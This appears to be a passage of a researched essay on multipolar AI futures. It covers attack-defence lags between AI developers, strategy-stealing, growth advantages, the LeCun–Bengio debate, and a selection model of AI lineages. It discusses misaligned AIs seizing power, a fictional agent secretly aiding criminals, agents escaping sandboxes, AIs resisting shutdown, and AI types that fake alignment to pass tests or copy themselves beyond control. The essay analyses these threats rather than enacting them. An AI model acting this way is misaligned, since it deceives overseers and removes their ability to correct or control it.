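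Tools that find and fix flaws automatically could give defenders a head start and so shorten the follower's defence time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that such tools could make it harder for a misaligned AI to disempower people. But if attackers had equally good tools, the result would again depend on what proportion of the flaws defenders had found.

### How long leads last

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one measure of language models' abilities, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no other model has led for as long as four months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a new model took the lead 17 times between February 2024 and the middle of 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

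Some of these changes may be too small to mean much. In one edition of Epoch AI's data, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, but the uncertainty range for each was more than ten points wide. A company also keeps its lead if its top model is overtaken by another of its own models.

Other groups are further behind. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months; its earlier estimate was three. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the true gap is almost twice what public tests show, so it could be closer to eight months. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

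These gaps can serve as the lag time in the model. The table below shows the longest the leader's attack could take and still succeed if a defence takes three days.

| Follower | Approximate lag | Longest successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Next model to take the lead | 7 weeks | 52 days |
| Best open-weight model | 4 months | 125 days |
| Best Chinese model | 7 months | 216 days |

An attack that takes 100 days would come too late to stop the closest rival, so the outcome would be multipolar. The attack could still disable every open-weight and Chinese system, leaving power with the AIs of a few American companies. If the attack took only a month, a seven-week lead would be enough to defeat every rival. Frequent changes of leader are therefore only weak evidence that several AIs will end up sharing power.

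The lags could be quite different once AIs are capable of such attacks. The index covers models that outsiders can test, and a company may be using a much better one privately. Automated research could also let the leader widen its lead, or help followers copy its methods sooner. Current data are more useful for checking claims about today's race than for predicting the lag at that stage.

### Whether many AIs would be safer

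Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that people would be safer with many powerful AIs than with one. Their main argument is a thought experiment in which every new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, the winner has a 10% chance of being aligned. If many AIs survive, about 10% of them will be aligned, by the law of large numbers. People would then almost certainly have some powerful allies, and might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do.

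The law of large numbers applies only if whether each AI turns out aligned is largely independent of the others. If 1,000 independent AIs each had a 10% chance of being aligned, the aligned share would be between 8% and 12% about 95% of the time. If they were all copies of one model, or came from one training method that works for all or for none, having many of them would be no safer than relying on a single dominant AI.

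Having some aligned AIs may not be enough, even if each AI's chance of being aligned is independent of the others'. Suppose ten AIs hold equal power, each has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, and people do well only if a certain number of the AIs are aligned.

| Aligned AIs needed, out of ten | Chance of having enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 0.2% |

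If each AI independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, ten AIs are safer than one when one or two aligned AIs are enough to protect people, but more dangerous when it takes three or more. With thousands of such AIs, people would almost certainly do well if aligned AIs could protect them with 5% of the power, but badly if that took 20%.

The balance between attack and defence decides how many AIs survive, and it also affects how much a minority can achieve. If defence is quick, several AIs are likely to survive, and a small aligned group has a good chance of holding out. This makes the thought experiment more plausible, because the worlds that end up with many AIs would tend to be ones where minorities are hard to destroy.

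An aligned AI that can protect itself may not be able to protect people. It could keep attackers out of its own computers while a misaligned AI released a pathogen or cut off the food supply. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that their model, which draws heavily on cybersecurity, is a poor fit for conflict between AIs and humans, and they think a more conventional model of war would work better.

People could also die in a war between AIs that were not hostile to them. In the example with ten AIs, if people need two allies, they have enough in 26% of cases. If wars killed them in more than about 62% of those cases, a single dominant AI would be safer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that enough persistent conflict could reverse their conclusion.

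*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* examines when war does the most damage, using a model of two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace with few weapons. When attack has a large advantage, wars are common but tend to be short and small. The states do worst in between, when they need large arsenals to deter attacks and the wars that do occur are large. If AIs behaved the same way, people might face the greatest danger when the leading AI's attack was strong enough to tempt it but too weak to end the fighting quickly.

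*Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds other risks on both sides. If many groups have advanced AI, more of them could build biological weapons or carry out major cyberattacks. But a single organization in charge of the most powerful AI could impose its values permanently, and people would compete ruthlessly to control it. The organization would probably also test its AI less thoroughly than many independent groups would, and so be easier for the AI to deceive. A nuclear-armed country might strike first if it expected to lose everything to a single winner. The essay concludes only that multipolar futures deserve more study.

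Even someone who prefers a world with many AIs might not want more companies to build them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that extra projects make it harder for humanity to decide against building power-seeking AI, or to find and disable it in time. More competition could also lead each company to take less care. If this halved each AI's chance of being aligned from 10% to 5%, the chance of getting at least two aligned AIs out of ten would fall from 26% to about 9%, slightly less than the 10% chance that a single AI would be aligned without the added competition.

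## Whether a share of power becomes a share of the future

Aligned AIs that survive with a tenth of the world's power may not keep that tenth. Their share could hold steady if they use money and computing capacity as well as others do, or shrink if misaligned AIs have better ways to expand. The best-known argument that shares tend to hold steady comes from Paul Christiano, who treats the claim as a useful approximation and lists eleven ways it could fail.

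### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano supposes that misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%. His **strategy-stealing assumption** is that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use a matching strategy to gain about as much flexible influence. For example, if the AI makes money by running a business, an aligned AI can run the same kind of business and pay the profits to its owners.

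AI researcher Jessica Taylor supplied the symmetry argument behind this. The people divide into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources, so that there are 100 players of equal size. If all of them can use the same strategies equally well, none has an advantage, so each can expect 1% of the final influence, and the 99 human groups together can expect 99%.

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about two-player board games in which an extra move can never hurt. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, and both would win, which is impossible. Neither the proof nor Christiano's assumption involves watching an opponent and copying its moves. The assumption requires only that an equally good strategy exists.

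Taylor's argument depends on several premises. The total amount of influence must be fixed, so that nobody can gain by destroying what others hold. Equal resources must give people and the AI equal options. Each human group must find and carry out strategies as well as the AI does, which in practice means having aligned AIs of similar ability. The human groups must not weaken one another more than they weaken the AI. Finally, for any good plan to reach one particular goal, such as filling the universe with paperclips, there must be a comparable plan for gaining flexible influence, because people don't yet know what they will want in the long run.

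Taylor proved her results only for restricted kinds of game, so the argument applies to the real world by analogy. One of her two theorems covers only coalitions of a certain size and assumes that they know the other players' strategies in advance.

Copying rivals' strategies protects majorities better than minorities. Christiano points out that a group can favour partners who share its values, and that others can copy this only if their own values are at least as common. Suppose aligned AIs hold 10% of the power. If the other 90% belongs to AIs with one shared aim, they can trade among themselves and shut the aligned AIs out. If it belongs to nine equally powerful AIs with different aims, the aligned group is as powerful as any rival and has a better chance of keeping its 10%.

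### Where the symmetry breaks

Christiano considers failed alignment the most important exception. If engineers can build clever AIs but cannot choose the AIs' aims, building one is a good strategy only for someone who happens to share its aims.

A reader of Christiano's essay asks how people would come to hold 99% of the resources. If they have solved alignment and don't fight one another, they will probably keep what they have. But if they use advanced AI without solving alignment, misaligned AIs will probably end up with most of the resources. The 99-to-1 case therefore best describes a world in which nearly all developers succeed at alignment and a few fail or deliberately build something harmful.

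Even with aligned AIs to help them, people have weaknesses that a misaligned AI may not share. They need food, clean air and time to decide what they want. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague, and people could not make the same threat in return. Christiano notes that machines also depend on complex infrastructure, so they could sometimes be the more vulnerable side.

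An enemy could also leave people alive and change their minds. If an aligned AI does whatever its owner wants, persuading the owner is enough to redirect it. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under strict controls, but many would refuse to live that way. If it is easier to convince people to maximize the complexity of the universe than to pursue subtler values, supporters of the simpler idea would also have an advantage in recruiting.

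Threats can give a group a larger share of the outcome than its share of power. In Christiano's example, 99% of agents have one set of values and 1% have another. The small group threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The large group gains nothing by making the same threat, since it already holds almost everything. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this problem is.

In a less extreme case from the AI Futures Project's story, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of taking over the world at only 10% and would probably lose an all-out conflict. They still get three-quarters of outer space by bargaining, because Elara-3 wants to prevent deaths and would rather accept a smaller share than risk losing everything.

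Some agents may also take risks that others refuse, such as using a profitable technology that could accidentally destroy the world. Christiano worries less about this, because he thinks it is much easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident.

A critic of the essay is more concerned about a surprise attack. The critic compares the situation to a gunfighter who plans to copy his opponent's strategy, finds out that it is "shoot first", and dies before he can use it. The critic thinks a hidden group with even 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of winning. If an AI that starts with 1% of resources has a 20% chance of eliminating everyone else, and shares otherwise stay the same, people's expected share of the future is 0.8 × 99%, or about 79%.

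Christiano responds to such worries by arguing that a large majority doesn't have to copy a minority, because it can stop the minority instead. That works only if the majority notices the threat in time, so an attacker would try to stay hidden until it was ready.

Misaligned AIs may find it easier to work together if their goals are simple enough to write down. They could agree on a weighted compromise between those goals and act as one. People who want resources but haven't yet decided how to use them would need institutions to manage what they owned jointly. Christiano thinks existing ways of sharing control are good enough to keep this disadvantage small.

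People also care about things other than the distant future. Suppose the AI has 1% of all resources and invests all of it in long-term influence, while people invest a tenth of their 99% and spend the rest on living well. The AI then makes 1/10.9 of the total investment, so its share rises from 1% to about 9%. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, part of which the majority could recover by taxing those who save the most.

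He concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to true to use for planning. Some readers found his list of ways it fails more convincing than his conclusion. But the size of these failures matters more than their number. People might lose a few percentage points of their share of the future through a difference in saving, whereas they would lose all of it in a successful first strike.

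### Understanding a strategy before using it

Wei Dai, who has written extensively on AI safety, objects that people may be unable to use a strategy they don't understand. Suppose an aligned AI serves its users' immediate wishes, such as making money while leaving them in charge of the company. A misaligned AI can plan decades ahead with superhuman skill. If its plan is too subtle for people to follow, they won't know to ask their own AI for something similar.

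Dai compares this to playing chess against a superhuman program. You may notice that your opponent is taking better positions, but knowing this doesn't help you find better moves. You could let your own program choose every move, but then you would no longer be directing the game.

Christiano answers that an aligned AI does not need to observe its rival's plan, because it can find the plan using the same methods of search and reasoning that the rival used. Its instructions can also be very broad. A user can ask the AI to gain influence that the user can direct later, rather than to start a car company. If the user expects a rival's resources to prove more useful, an AI that serves the user well will gather the same kind.

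This reply still requires the aligned AI to judge which resources would be useful for many goals and which tradeoffs its user would reject, whereas the misaligned AI can work backwards from a definite goal. Christiano wants the aligned AI to rely on what the user would prefer after careful thought. Dai points out that such an AI might resist an attempt to shut it down if it believed the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running.

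Christiano accepts that developers may want AIs to allow shutdown in all cases, as a precaution against mistakes. This puts those AIs at a disadvantage against rivals with no such limit, because an AI that waits for approval loses time, and one that drops every plan its user can't evaluate may lose its best plans. The disadvantage is smaller if people can check a plan without fully understanding it, for example with help from other AIs. Christiano expects them to manage this, but Dai thinks nobody has explained in enough detail how an AI could remain under human control and still compete.

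### Growth for its own sake

Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?* supposes that people can direct AIs toward whatever they value. He separates labour from the values that direct it. If parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, but the parents' values determine its purpose. In the same way, AIs could do nearly all the work in a future economy while human values determined its purpose. People would then be unable to compete with AIs for jobs, but their values might still be competitive.

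Many familiar worries about competition concern outcomes that everyone dislikes. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals and could spend the savings on other things. They can escape the race if they can make promises that each trusts the other to keep. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that they can, because better technology may make such promises easier to enforce.

He worries more about agents that want what the others are trying to avoid. His main example is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An AI that wants paperclips has a reason to stop burning resources eventually, because it needs something to make paperclips from, but a locust-like agent has no such reason. It might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Nobody can persuade it that a slower race would be better for everyone, because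 it doesn't mind the waste.

Carlsmith also lists more ordinary disadvantages of good values. People who refuse to lie or steal give up some ways of winning. The most competitive strategy might involve great suffering or tyranny, which would defeat the purpose for someone who wanted to prevent them. Agents that don't stop to reflect may move faster, even if they make mistakes by their own standards. These disadvantages come from the content of the values rather than the difficulty of training an AI to have them, so better training methods would not remove them.

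During questions after the talk, Carlsmith conceded that his argument lets him choose the most dangerous rival from all possible value systems. A real misaligned AI might have scruples or weaknesses, and nobody may ever build a locust. He also acknowledged that even a world of locusts might contain some things worth having. Locusts would need great intelligence to build spaceships and win wars, and consciousness might come with intelligence. But he thinks such a world could plausibly be very bad, so people should not just leave the outcome to competition.

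An audience member suggested that markets reward AIs for giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to demand in proportion to the buyers' money. If most of the money belonged to AIs that wanted staples and paperclips, the market would efficiently supply those.

### How a growth advantage compounds

A small but lasting growth advantage can eventually outweigh a very large head start. Suppose one group starts with 1 unit of resources and everyone else has 99. In each period, the small group's resources grow by 10% relative to the others'. After t periods, the ratio between them is 1.1ᵗ/99, so they draw level when 1.1ᵗ = 99:

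t = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 4.595 / 0.0953 ≈ 48 periods

With a 50% advantage, the calculation is 4.595 / 0.405, or about 11 periods.

| Periods | Share with a 10% advantage | Share with a 50% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 37% |
| 20 | 6.4% | 97% |
| 30 | 15% | Over 99.9% |
| 40 | 31% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 54% | Over 99.9% |
| 60 | 75% | Over 99.9% |

With the smaller advantage, the group still has only 15% of the total after 30 periods, so people might see little reason for alarm until most of the time for an easy response has passed.

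Here, "10% faster" means that the group's resources multiply by 1.1 relative to everyone else's in each period. If instead the group's growth rate were a tenth higher, at 5.5% per period compared with 5% for the others, it would need about 967 periods to catch up.

If the group starts with 0.1% of resources instead of 1%, a 10% advantage still brings it level with the majority after about 72 periods, only 24 later. For a group that starts with 1%, halving the advantage to 5% delays this to about 94 periods, and removing the advantage prevents it altogether. The majority could remove the advantage by taxing away one-eleventh of the group's holdings each period. Because ten-elevenths of 1.1 is 1, the group's share would stay at 1%.

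Enforceable property rights would also help, but mainly if they came early. Suppose groups expand only by claiming unowned resources, none remain after 20 periods, and owners can keep what they hold. A group with a 10% advantage would then stop at about 6% of all resources, but one with a 50% advantage would already hold 97%, which its property rights would protect.

Secure property also depends on being able to defend it with few resources. If owners need large arsenals to keep what they have, a group that enjoys building weapons for their own sake won't agree to limit them.

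A commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that defence has the advantage in space at perhaps 80%, and so estimates that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. The estimate assumes that all the value is safe if defence has the advantage and all of it is lost otherwise. The commenter also worries about a race to launch the first space probes, which would favour those who spend less time thinking, and that a small group could one day trigger a physical disaster that destroys everything.

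Compounding may also be a poor model of expansion through space, because nothing travels faster than light. If two groups spread at steady speeds in separate regions, one that travels 1% faster reaches only about 3% more volume (1.01³ ≈ 1.03), and that percentage doesn't grow with time. But if both are heading for the same galaxies, the faster group gets to all of them first. Steady compounding better describes a young economy, in which each factory or data centre helps build the next.

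The surest way to avoid the problem would be to stop people from creating such agents, or to limit how fast anyone may expand, reproduce or arm. Carlsmith finds this frightening too, because a government strong enough to enforce such limits everywhere could become a tyranny or stop the world from learning anything new. It would also have to prevent the same competition within its own ranks. He still thinks the best futures probably require considerable limits on competition, at least for agents that want growth above all else.

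### What helps each side

Over a shorter period, the outcome may depend more on what aligned and misaligned AIs can do than on how fast they grow. The AI Futures Project's commentary on its scenario lists two main advantages for each side.

Aligned AIs have an advantage in showing that they are trustworthy, because they don't have to keep a false account consistent with every log, test and witness. If people can tell which AIs are aligned, those AIs also gain human support. In the story, this support brings Elara-3 enough computing capacity to overtake its more capable rivals.

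Misaligned AIs have more freedom to do harm than aligned AIs, which developers train to be harmless. A misaligned AI can choose whichever area favours the attacker, such as hacking, biological weapons or psychological manipulation, and it can act without permission. Agent-4 secretly helps criminal gangs, which makes desperate governments more willing to hand their policing to Agent-4. Elara-3 would never consider this, or would at least have to ask its developers first.

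These advantages take effect at different speeds. A lie may take months to be exposed, and people need time to check the evidence and move computing capacity to the AI they trust. An attack can succeed before any of that happens. Even in this fairly hopeful story, the result depends on timing. According to the commentary, Agent-4 and its ally would have taken over if they had had more time before Elara-3 overtook them.

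Human support also depends on what people want to believe. In the scenario, more than a dozen governments refuse to join the American inspection scheme and start using Agent-4, because they fear American dominance and Agent-4 tells them that it refused to serve that dominance. One reader doubts that the public would respond even to clear evidence of misalignment, and expects people to forget it after a day in the news. An aligned AI therefore benefits from evidence in its favor only as far as people act on that evidence.

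The story is weaker evidence about which side has the greater advantage, because its writers chose the outcome. The lead writer says Elaris Labs succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues, and that a version in which the final agreement collapses also seems plausible to him. The list is still useful for identifying what could shift the balance. Faster ways to check an AI's honesty would help aligned AIs, and a new weapon that nobody can defend against would help misaligned ones.

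### Good AIs as police

Yann LeCun expects good AIs to defeat bad ones. In an interview with the journalist Perrigo, he argued that AI systems will be subservient because people set their goals, and that nobody would buy one with a drive to dominate. Asked what would happen if someone deliberately gave an AI that drive, he replied, "it's my good AI against your bad AI." He said smarter, good AIs would take down the bad ones, much as police and armies deal with dangerous people.

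He gave a further reason in a debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He argued that a machine built only to neutralize a dangerous AI would always win if it had similar computing resources, because specialized machines beat general ones.

LeCun also said in Seoul in October 2026 that AI advances gradually across many fields, so no AI with superhuman powers could suddenly appear and rule humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He sees more danger in a few companies controlling everyone's information. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls concentrated power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". He thinks locking AI away for safety would increase that danger.

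In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio rejects a similar argument, that if everyone had a powerful AI, the good AIs would win because most people are good. He writes that an owner's good intentions do not guarantee that the AI behaves well, because it may pick up dangerous subgoals, such as preserving itself, while pursuing a harmless goal. Even a large majority of good AIs might not stop a few bad ones in time.

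Bengio's main example is a biological weapon. An attacker could develop one in secret and release it everywhere at once, leaving defenders to search for a cure while the disease spreads. Human attackers rarely use such weapons because the disease could also kill them and their allies, but that risk would not deter an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity.

LeCun and Bengio disagree first about whether owners' intentions carry over to their AIs. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that LeCun blames the incidents of 2026 on leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers test AI. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, stresses that agents coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, including cyberattacks. A leaky sandbox explains how the agents got out but not why they tried. The agents' conduct supports Bengio's claim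 that good intentions are not enough, even if they had no lasting aim against people.

They also disagree about how much warning defenders will have. If abilities improve gradually and many groups have similar AIs, defenders are likely to be about as capable as any attacker. LeCun's comparison between specialized and general machines depends on this, since it assumes that both have similar computing resources. It also assumes that defenders know what to specialize in. Suppose their AIs stop 99% of attacks in four areas but only 60% in a fifth. The average is about 91%, but an attacker who knows the weak area can target it and succeed 40% of the time.

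Finally, the comparison with police works best for harms that a society can survive, such as robberies, because police don't need to prevent every one. If each attempt to cause a global catastrophe had a 1% chance of success, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed. Good AIs could reduce the number of attempts by finding dangerous systems early, and Bengio agrees that people should try to develop such countermeasures. But if the first sign of an attack is a disease that has already spread around the world, the defenders' greater numbers can only limit the damage.

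## Selection among AI lineages

Good AIs could also become less common without anyone attacking them. Companies make more copies of the AIs that earn money and switch off those that don't, so the mix can shift even if no developer intends it and no AI changes its aims. Natural selection occurs when individuals differ, pass on their differences, and leave more or fewer descendants because of them. AIs already meet these conditions because developers train many variants, new models inherit data and methods from old ones, and all of them compete for computing capacity and money. A **lineage** is a family of AI copies and successors that share weights or a training recipe.

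### Selfish traits and the breeder's objection

Hendrycks argued in 2023 that this process favours selfish AIs. He uses "selfish" in the biological sense, for traits that help their carrier spread at the expense of others, so an AI can be selfish without having selfish feelings. If two AIs do the same job equally well, but one also hides its mistakes and makes its users depend on it, that one will probably stay in use longer, and developers will build more AIs like it. A company that dislikes these traits still has to compete with rivals that tolerate them.

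Evolution has also produced much cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that its usual causes would protect people. Animals tend to help relatives, who share their genes, and partners who can return the favour. AIs would be more closely related to one another than to us, and we may soon have little to offer them.

The main objection is that people do the selecting. Dog breeders turned wolves into animals that families trust with their children by keeping the tame ones and getting rid of the rest. AI developers have even more control, since they can change a model directly and test thousands of versions. If customers and regulators reject deceptive AIs, competition should make honest ones more common.

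However, breeders can select only for what they notice. Farmers who weeded their fields by eye unintentionally bred weeds that look like the crop. Whether selection among AIs works more like dog breeding or weeding depends on how well people can tell helpful AIs from those that only seem helpful, and on whether AIs still need human help to spread.

### A model of shared failures

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, quantify both of these conditions. Their model follows AI lineages through many cycles of training and deployment, each lasting about three months to a year. In every cycle, each copy either does something useful for people, which reduces its own growth, or puts everything it earns into making more copies. They call the first kind aligned and the second self-directed. These labels describe only what a copy does, so a self-directed copy could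 be a misaligned agent or a neutral one whose owner reinvests all its earnings.

Sometimes a failure hits the whole lineage at once. For example, attackers might exploit a flaw in the shared weights, or a power cut might stop the data centres. People then help some copies to recover, and they try to choose the aligned ones. They may also reward copies in normal times with money or hardware. The model uses these quantities:

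- **f** is the aligned share, the fraction of a lineage's copies that act for people in a given cycle.
- **p** is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle.
- **s** is targeting accuracy. People help an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s.
- **h** is how many copies human help restores, per copy helped, after a failure.
- **a** is how many copies each copy can restore without human help.
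- **m** is how many copies a self-directed copy can pay for in a normal cycle.
- **c** is the alignment cost, as a fraction of m.
- **B** is the reward for a copy that people favour in a normal cycle, also as a fraction of m.

On average, each copy leaves this many copies in the next cycle:

| | After a shared failure | In a normal cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned copy | sh + a | m(1 − c + sB) |
| Self-directed copy | (1 − s)h + a | m(1 + (1 − s)B) |

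Growth compounds, so one terrible cycle can cancel many good ones. A lineage that doubles ten times and then loses every copy has nothing left. Lo and Zhao therefore measure long-run growth by the average logarithm of growth per cycle:

G(f) = p ln[(1 − s)h + a + frh] + (1 − p) ln[m(1 + (1 − s)B + f(rB − c))]

Here r is 2s − 1, the difference between an aligned copy's chance of getting help and a self-directed copy's. The first term covers shared failures, where a larger aligned share helps the lineage recover. The second covers normal cycles, where a larger aligned share slows the lineage down unless rewards compensate.

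The lineage with the highest G eventually outnumbers the others. Theorem 1 in the paper gives the aligned share of that lineage, f*, provided people restore at least some copies:

- If s = ½, then f* = 0.
- If s is above ½ and rB is at least c, then f* = 1.
- If s is above ½ and rB is less than c, then f* = p(1 + (1 − s)B)/(c − rB) − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(a/h)/r, where any result below 0 counts as 0 and any result above 1 counts as 1.

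In the first case, people hand out help at random, so aligned copies are at a disadvantage and get nothing extra to offset it. This remains true even if their work makes people richer and better at repairing data centres, because every lineage benefits from the repairs. Dependence on people is therefore not enough to favour AIs that help them. In the second case, people give aligned copies enough extra to offset the disadvantage, so alignment wins even if failures are rare.

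In the third case, alignment works like insurance. The first part of the formula, which Lo and Zhao call the **hedge**, is the value of having some copies that people will rescue. It rises as failure becomes more likely and falls as the burden of alignment grows. The second part, **leakage**, is the help that self-directed copies get by mistake, which gives the lineage some of the protection without the burden. The third, **substitution**, is the protection the lineage gets from repairing itself.

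### How much alignment survives

Suppose a shared failure has a 2% chance of happening in each cycle, alignment costs 10% of a copy's growth, and there are no rewards and no self-repair. With perfect targeting, only aligned copies survive a failure. Leaving out constants, the growth rate is then

0.02 ln f + 0.98 ln(1 − 0.1f)

Long-run growth is highest when 0.02/f = 0.098/(1 − 0.1f), which gives f = 0.2, so 20% of the winning lineage's copies are aligned. A lineage with no aligned copies would grow faster until the first failure and then vanish. One with only aligned copies would lose 10% of its growth in every normal cycle. After 100 cycles with two failures, it would be about 1/170 the size of a 20% lineage that started at the same size.

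Mistakes reduce the aligned share quickly. At 90% accuracy, leakage is 0.98 × 0.1/0.8, or about 12 percentage points, which leaves an aligned share of about 8%. Below an accuracy of about 85.5%, selection favours no alignment at all. A little self-repair has a similar effect:

| Targeting accuracy | No self-repair | 5% of human capacity | 10% of human capacity | 20% of human capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
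| 100% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 90% accuracy, alignment disappears once AIs can do 6.3% as much as people can to repair AIs. They would still depend on people for nearly all their repairs, so what Hendrycks worries about could happen long before AIs become independent.

Rewards in normal times are much more effective. At 90% accuracy, a reward worth 5% of a copy's normal growth raises the aligned share from 8% to 21%. A reward of 12.5% fully offsets the expected disadvantage of alignment, so selection favours full alignment and self-repair no longer matters. This is the closest the model comes to the breeder's world. People can favour helpful AIs without waiting for a disaster, but they need to reward them more and mostly reward the right ones.

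### How the support for alignment can fail

Lineages might also spend some of their earnings on self-repair. In the example with 90% accuracy, each unit of growth that a lineage gives up for alignment brings 0.8h/0.1, or 8h, in extra human help after a failure. If a unit spent on self-repair gives more protection than that, the fastest-growing lineage drops alignment entirely. The change is sudden because both kinds of spending give the same kind of protection, so a lineage grows fastest by using only the one that gives more per unit.

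Growth in the number of AIs can do the same without any new technology. If people target perfectly and self-repair starts at 2% of the help that people can give each copy, the aligned share is 18%. If the number of AIs then grows tenfold while total human help stays the same, each copy gets a tenth as much help, and self-repair rises to 20% of it. The aligned share falls to 0.4%. The loss becomes permanent if AIs can keep growing in number without people. If they can't, failures keep reducing their numbers, and alignment may return.

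Dilution matters most for help that people must give to one copy at a time, such as an engineer's attention. A software patch can repair a million copies as easily as one, and in another part of the paper Lo and Zhao treat human help as if it worked like a patch.

Telling aligned AIs from self-directed ones also takes effort, and if everyone benefits from the result, each person has a reason to leave the checking to others. In the model, people either check AIs or help them at random, and they pass this habit on to their children. If both groups benefit equally from aligned AI, those who check always do worse, because only they spend effort on checking.

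A private benefit can sustain checking only if enough people already do it. In the example without self-repair, accuracy must be above 85.5% for any alignment to survive. If some people target perfectly and the rest choose at random, at least 71% must target. When fewer do, there is no alignment, so those who target gain nothing from the effort and their numbers fall further.

This part of the model is hard to apply to real societies. Human generations last 25 to 30 years, and people change their habits much faster than that. Governments also pay for many public goods, such as food inspection, that few people would fund on their own. A similar problem may arise sooner among companies, if those that pay for careful checks lose business to those that rely on other companies' checks.

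### Penalties and apparent compliance

People can also restrict AIs directly, for example by refusing to run those that fail a test. To study this, Lo and Zhao leave out shared failures and rewards and compare four types of AI. One is self-directed and another complies with human wishes. A "display" type is self-directed but spends resources to look aligned, and an "escape" type spends resources to copy itself where people have no control.

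In the example, compliance reduces growth by 10%, display by 15% and escape by 20%. Tests misjudge 10% of self-directed and compliant copies. With a penalty of 0.3, a copy that fails the test loses 30% of its growth. The table shows each type's growth relative to that of a self-directed copy that faces no penalty.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
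| 0.3 | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56. A weaker penalty leaves self-directed AIs ahead, and a stronger one hurts compliant AIs too, because tests sometimes fail them by mistake, while display and escape avoid any penalty.

If tests misjudged 30% of copies instead of 10%, compliance would need a penalty above 0.23 to beat self-direction and below 0.19 to beat display, so no penalty would work. The same would be true if looking aligned took fewer resources than being aligned. Better tests therefore help more than harsher penalties, especially if they make faking take more resources.

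Alignment that people achieve through control may not last once control ends. If people then help AIs at random and alignment makes AIs multiply 5% less per cycle, the ratio of fully aligned copies to self-directed ones falls to about 8% of its starting value after 50 cycles (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077). The decline can also be so slow that an AI population looks well aligned for decades after selection has turned against alignment. In simulations where people kept targeting their help, the average aligned share stayed at 87% or more through the first 50 cycles but eventually settled between 20% and 48%. Typical runs took between 600 and 2,200 cycles to get close to their final level.

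To control AI, people must also stay able to act without it. Lo and Zhao assume that keeping this ability slows people's growth but protects them when AI systems fail. If it reduces growth by 30%, and AI systems fail in 3% of human generations, selection favours keeping only 10% of the ability. As AI becomes more reliable, people keep less independence, which is one way gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone choosing it.

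### Enough alignment for people to survive

Selection might preserve some alignment but too little to keep people alive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity helps the human population grow, that self-directed activity shrinks it, and that both effects get stronger as AIs come to outnumber people. If the effects have no upper limit, people need an aligned share above

harm/(benefit + harm)

where both are measured per unit of AI activity. If a unit of self-directed activity does as much harm as a unit of aligned activity does good, more than half of all AI activity must be aligned. The 20% that survives with perfect targeting is enough only if the harm is less than a quarter of the benefit. With the 8% that survives at 90% accuracy, the harm would have to be less than about a twelfth of the benefit.

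When AIs can grow without human help, both success and failure can be self-reinforcing. A larger human population can restore more AIs, which makes alignment more valuable to the AIs, and more aligned AIs help the population grow. A shrinking population has the opposite effect. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations with the same starting point and different random failures, and people came out ahead within ten generations in 52% of them. In one pair of runs, people survived when five failures hit the AIs in the first human generation but died out when only one did. The extra failures slowed the AIs and gave the population time to grow.

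In this model, AIs with no ability to repair themselves cannot drive people to extinction. As the human population falls, fewer people are left to restore AIs after each failure, so the AI population also falls and does less harm. This dependence gives people some protection even if alignment is low.

Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random sets of values from wide ranges, with no rewards and no self-repair, to see how often selection would favour enough alignment. The aligned share was high enough in 2.4% of the sets. Adding a reward of 20% of normal growth raised this to 36%. Nobody knows realistic values for the main quantities, so these percentages are not probabilities of survival. The ranges for failures, costs, accuracy and the required share all contributed to the low result, and relaxing all four together raised it to 99.7%.

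### Costs, copies and who does the restoring

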